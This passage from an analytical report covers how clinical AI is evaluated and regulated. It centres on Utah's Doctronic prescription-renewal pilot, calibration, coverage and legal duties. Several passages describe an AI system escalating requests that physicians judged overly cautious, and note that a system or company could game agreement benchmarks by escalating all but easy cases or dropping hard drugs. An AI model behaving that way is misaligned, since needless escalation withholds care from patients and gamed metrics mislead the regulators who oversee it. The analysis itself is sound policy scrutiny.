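|---|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain medicine in general, without personal advice | "What is MRI?" | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract, organise and summarise information | List the drugs in a discharge note | Correct and complete extraction, claims traceable to sources |
| L2, decision support | Recommend something for a particular patient | "Is an MRI appropriate?" | Consistent reasoning, calibration, risk–coverage curves, rate of unsafe advice |
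| L3, supervised agent | Use software to prepare an action for a clinician to approve | Draft an order and queue it for signature | Success under supervision, correct use of tools, a full audit record |

Calibration becomes a central requirement at L2, where Ye and colleagues want evaluators to plot errors against coverage, with an adjustable option for the model to answer "I don't know" or escalate the case.

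The scale ends at L3, where a clinician still signs off every action. Ye and colleagues mention agents that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps alone, but only as a future possibility. The scale therefore doesn't list what evidence a hospital would need to send some replies without a nurse reading them, which is the riskiest thing it could do. The levels also rank uses by what the model does, not by the harm an error could cause. A model that queues a blood test for a clinician to sign is at L3, while a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to rest would be at L2 because it only gives advice, even though nobody checks that advice before the patient follows it.

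Ye and colleagues prefer a system that answers 20% of cases with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 80% accuracy. On 1,000 cases, the first system makes 2 errors and leaves 800 cases to staff, while the second makes 160 errors and leaves 200. If the staff make no mistakes, the first system is better whenever avoiding one error is worth more than about four extra reviews. Most medical decisions meet that condition, but the hospital also needs enough staff to review 800 cases.

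### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including emergency triage software and many medical devices that use AI. These duties have not yet taken effect. Article 13 requires developers to tell buyers how accurate a system is, how that accuracy was measured and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it, and that the design help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

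None of the three articles mentions calibration or abstention, and none sets an error rate. A developer could declare an accuracy of 95% without revealing that the model assigns the same confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones. Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret a model's output properly. A regulator might argue that nobody can do this for such a model, but the text does not say so.

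In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional and let that person independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. The exemption depends on who makes the decision, and its conditions don't cover calibration or when the software should decline to answer.

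The FDA has so far left the best-known American test of autonomous AI in medicine, the use of AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, to the state, which authorised it. In January 2026 the agency declined to comment and said the issue was outside its purview, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review). By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, although federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

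### Prescription renewals in Utah

In October 2025, Utah agreed to suspend enforcement of some licensing rules for 12 months so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could renew prescriptions with an AI system. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from antihistamines and contraceptives to antidepressants, insulin-free diabetes treatments and blood thinners. It lets the system renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

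A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system compares the photo with records in Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It passes the case to a physician if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the information conflicts, the case is complex or outside the guidelines, or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't give their values.

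Doctronic gains autonomy in three phases, and Utah has used the same structure for two narrower pilots. In one, Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In the other, Nolla Health prescribes eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Company | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Continuing check |
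|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% each month |

Doctronic's agreement requires physician reviews for only 250 patients in total, although Becker's reported that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That is little more than one patient per drug on the list. Since common drugs will account for most requests, many of the others could lose advance review before a physician has checked any of their renewals. Even if none of the first 1,250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one in 400.

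Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study provides little evidence on whether a patient should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

### The first five months of results

The state published results on actual renewals in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes them. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

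Every 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals and 280 escalations. The first physician wouldn't have approved about 65 of the renewals as they stood, and a physician would have thought about 87 of the escalations unnecessary. In the terms used for other models, coverage was 72%, and selective risk was 9% if each of the first physician's objections counts as an error.

Doctronic also reported that either the first or a second physician found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. A fair second review would cover a random sample of all the recommendations.

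The sample was also small. If 250 patients made one request each, the system would recommend about 180 renewals, and a disagreement rate of 9% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 14%. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

Doctronic's agreement names benchmarks for each phase, such as the approval rate and the rate of agreement with physicians, but it sets no pass marks, and none of the benchmarks measures calibration. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail that test, but a physician might fail too. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's system as often as they agree with each other. If two physicians agree on 91% of renewals, a 98% requirement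 measures something other than competence. A system could meet it by learning the habits of its particular reviewers, or by escalating all but the easiest requests.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after the overly cautious escalations. That may help patients, but the 91% figure won't apply to the retuned system, and physicians should check a sample of the additional renewals separately.

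### Missing records and unsuitable drugs

Some of the uncertainty about a renewal comes from information the system doesn't have. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent blood test, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. A patient may not mention these, and the system could then assign high confidence to a renewal that the missing information would rule out.

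The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three responses: requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or arrange a video appointment, requiring it to offer both and record why patients decline, or changing nothing. The Office chose the second. It feared that the first would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

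The Office argues that strictly requiring health records would add little safety because the drug list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, it proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. These precautions are sensible, but they undercut the argument for making health records optional. A better rule would require records for the drugs whose safety depends on them and keep records optional for antihistamines.

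The Office proposes that the system ask patients about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each blood thinner renewal. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Unlike a confidence threshold, this rule works even when the model's confidence is wrong, as long as the system asks the right questions and the patient answers them correctly.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic analysed the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because Doctronic will measure most of them in later phases. HealthDay reports that the state has since kept the programme but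 dropped two drugs.

Utah has changed its process for newer pilots. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, and two other companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight. The state has also signed agreements under which the hospital systems University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health will test AI tools and report their findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

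### What developers allow and disclaim

Developers also restrict how customers may use their models. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A hospital whose nurse reads every reply would clearly comply, but it is less clear whether a physician who checks 5% of replies a month later is appropriately involved. The rule requires a professional's involvement but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so a hospital can't use it to decide how many replies the professional should read.

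A developer can offer a medical service while disclaiming responsibility for it, as Doctronic did in its terms of service. The Utah Office found that the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at \$200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. Yet Doctronic had taken out malpractice insurance that holds its system to a physician's standard, according to Becker's. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot.

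Liability affects the choice of threshold. A company that earns a fee for each renewal and pays at most \$200 for an error has a financial reason to approve more requests than patients would want. If it has to pay for the full harm, its costs move closer to those a hospital should use to set a threshold.

### One model and three uses

In this invented example, a hospital is considering three uses for one model, each with 1,000 cases a day: drafting notes after appointments, renewing prescriptions, and telling patients who message the hospital that they can stay at home without being seen. The hospital asks the same questions about each use and gets these answers.

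| | Drafting notes | Renewing prescriptions | Sending patients home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical serious error | Wrong detail in the record | Patient stays on an unsafe drug | Missed emergency |
| Error rate the hospital permits | 3% of finished notes | 1% of automatic renewals | 0.1% of patients sent home |
| AUROC of confidence, easier cases | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC of confidence, harder cases | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
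| Coverage at the permitted rate | 0%, clinicians read every draft | 60% | 10% |
| How often two reviewers agree | 97% | 93% | 75% |
| Daily staff time for reviews | 17 hours | 20 hours | 45 hours |

When a language model drafts clinical notes, the clinician who saw the patient reads each draft, so the hospital should judge the finished notes. Suppose 8% of drafts contain a serious error, clinicians catch three-quarters of those, and 3% of the notes clinicians write themselves contain a serious error. Then 2% of the finished notes are wrong, and the hospital can permit this use as long as clinicians keep reading carefully. If they catch fewer than five in eight of the errors, the notes will be worse than before. The hospital could use the model's confidence to mark doubtful sentences, but the decision depends more on the clinicians' attention, which the hospital can test by planting errors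 in drafts.

Of the 1,000 prescription renewal requests, 800 come from patients with recent test results and 200 from patients without them. The model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones well in the first group and poorly in the second. At the permitted error rate, the model can renew 600 of the 800 requests and none of the 200. Pharmacists handle the other 400, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each.

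Those 400 requests are harder than average, though. If they take five minutes each, the pharmacists need 33 hours a day. A hospital that has staffed only 20 hours would finish 240 reviews a day, and the queue would grow by 160. The hospital should time the deferred cases before it reassigns staff.

If two pharmacists disagree on 7% of requests, the hospital also can't show an error rate of 1% by comparing the model with one pharmacist's labels. It could have three pharmacists review a random sample of the automatic renewals and count an error when at least two consider the renewal unsafe. The sample would need about 300 renewals without an error to support the 1% limit.

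Even then, 600 renewals a day could include six wrong ones. That may be acceptable for an antihistamine but not for a blood thinner. The hospital could permit automatic renewals for lower-risk drugs and patients with recent results, with a pharmacist approving each one at first. It would send all other requests to the pharmacists and add each new group of drugs only after testing it.

The model can meet the limit of one missed emergency per 1,000 patients sent home unseen only if it answers 100 of the 1,000 messages. To support that limit, the hospital needs about 3,000 such answers with no missed emergency. At that rate, the hospital would have to run the model in the background on 30,000 messages, or a month's worth, and find out what happened to the patients. Nurses' opinions can't replace those outcomes, because two nurses agree on only 75% of messages.

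The benefit would be small. Nurses would be spared 100 messages a day, or five hours of work, and still have 900 to review. At the permitted error rate, the model would miss one emergency every ten days, so the hospital would be accepting one missed emergency for every 50 hours of nursing time saved. If nurses missed emergencies just as often in these messages, the model would save time without adding harm. The hospital should refuse this use until it has measured the nurses' error rate.

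The hospital could still let the model move likely emergencies to the front of the nurses' queue. A false alarm would delay other patients slightly, and a missed emergency would wait with the other messages for a nurse. It would have to limit how long any message can wait, because the model could otherwise push a missed emergency to the back of the queue.

### Should a number decide?

A company can meet a numerical limit without making its system any safer. For example, Doctronic could raise its agreement rate from 91% to 98% by escalating more requests or dropping the harder drugs. Regulators should report coverage next to the error rate, test the system on requests that the company didn't select, and report results for each group of drugs.

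A regulator has to make contested judgements whether or not it sets a fixed limit. People disagree about how bad each error is, and physicians disagree about which renewals are errors at all. Critics can also raise these disagreements as an objection to fixed limits, but without a limit, nobody outside the regulator can see how it made the judgements. Because Utah set no pass mark for Doctronic, officials could present 91% as a success or as a reason for more review. The state can cancel the pilot if the company misses its safety benchmarks, but that power is hard to assess because the benchmarks have no published values.

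Many physicians would prefer a person to judge every case. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued in April that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness. A fixed list of questions may not reveal it.

The Utah Office replies that ordinary renewals often don't receive such care. Covering clinicians approve them from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills from their own records. The Office also cites an estimate that failure to take medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so delays also cause harm. That estimate overstates what faster renewals could achieve. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare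 that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug.

The Office acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with ordinary care, which is that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing records also matter most in long-term treatment. If queue-based renewals are as careless as the Office suggests, the state could have physicians review a random sample of them by the same method used for Doctronic's, to learn whether the AI system is better than the care it replaces.

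The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't show that the system should ever reach the third phase. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after its initial approval without the same scrutiny. Case-by-case decisions by officials are especially open to this, because each small expansion can look reasonable compared with the last.

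A numerical limit works best as a necessary but not sufficient condition for permitting a use. Utah could have measured how often two independent physicians agree on renewals and required Doctronic's system to do at least as well before any renewal was issued without prior review. If the system had failed, it would have stayed in the first phase. If it had passed, officials and physicians would still have had to decide whether flecainide belonged on the list, which patients needed a recent blood test, and who would pay when a renewal caused harm.
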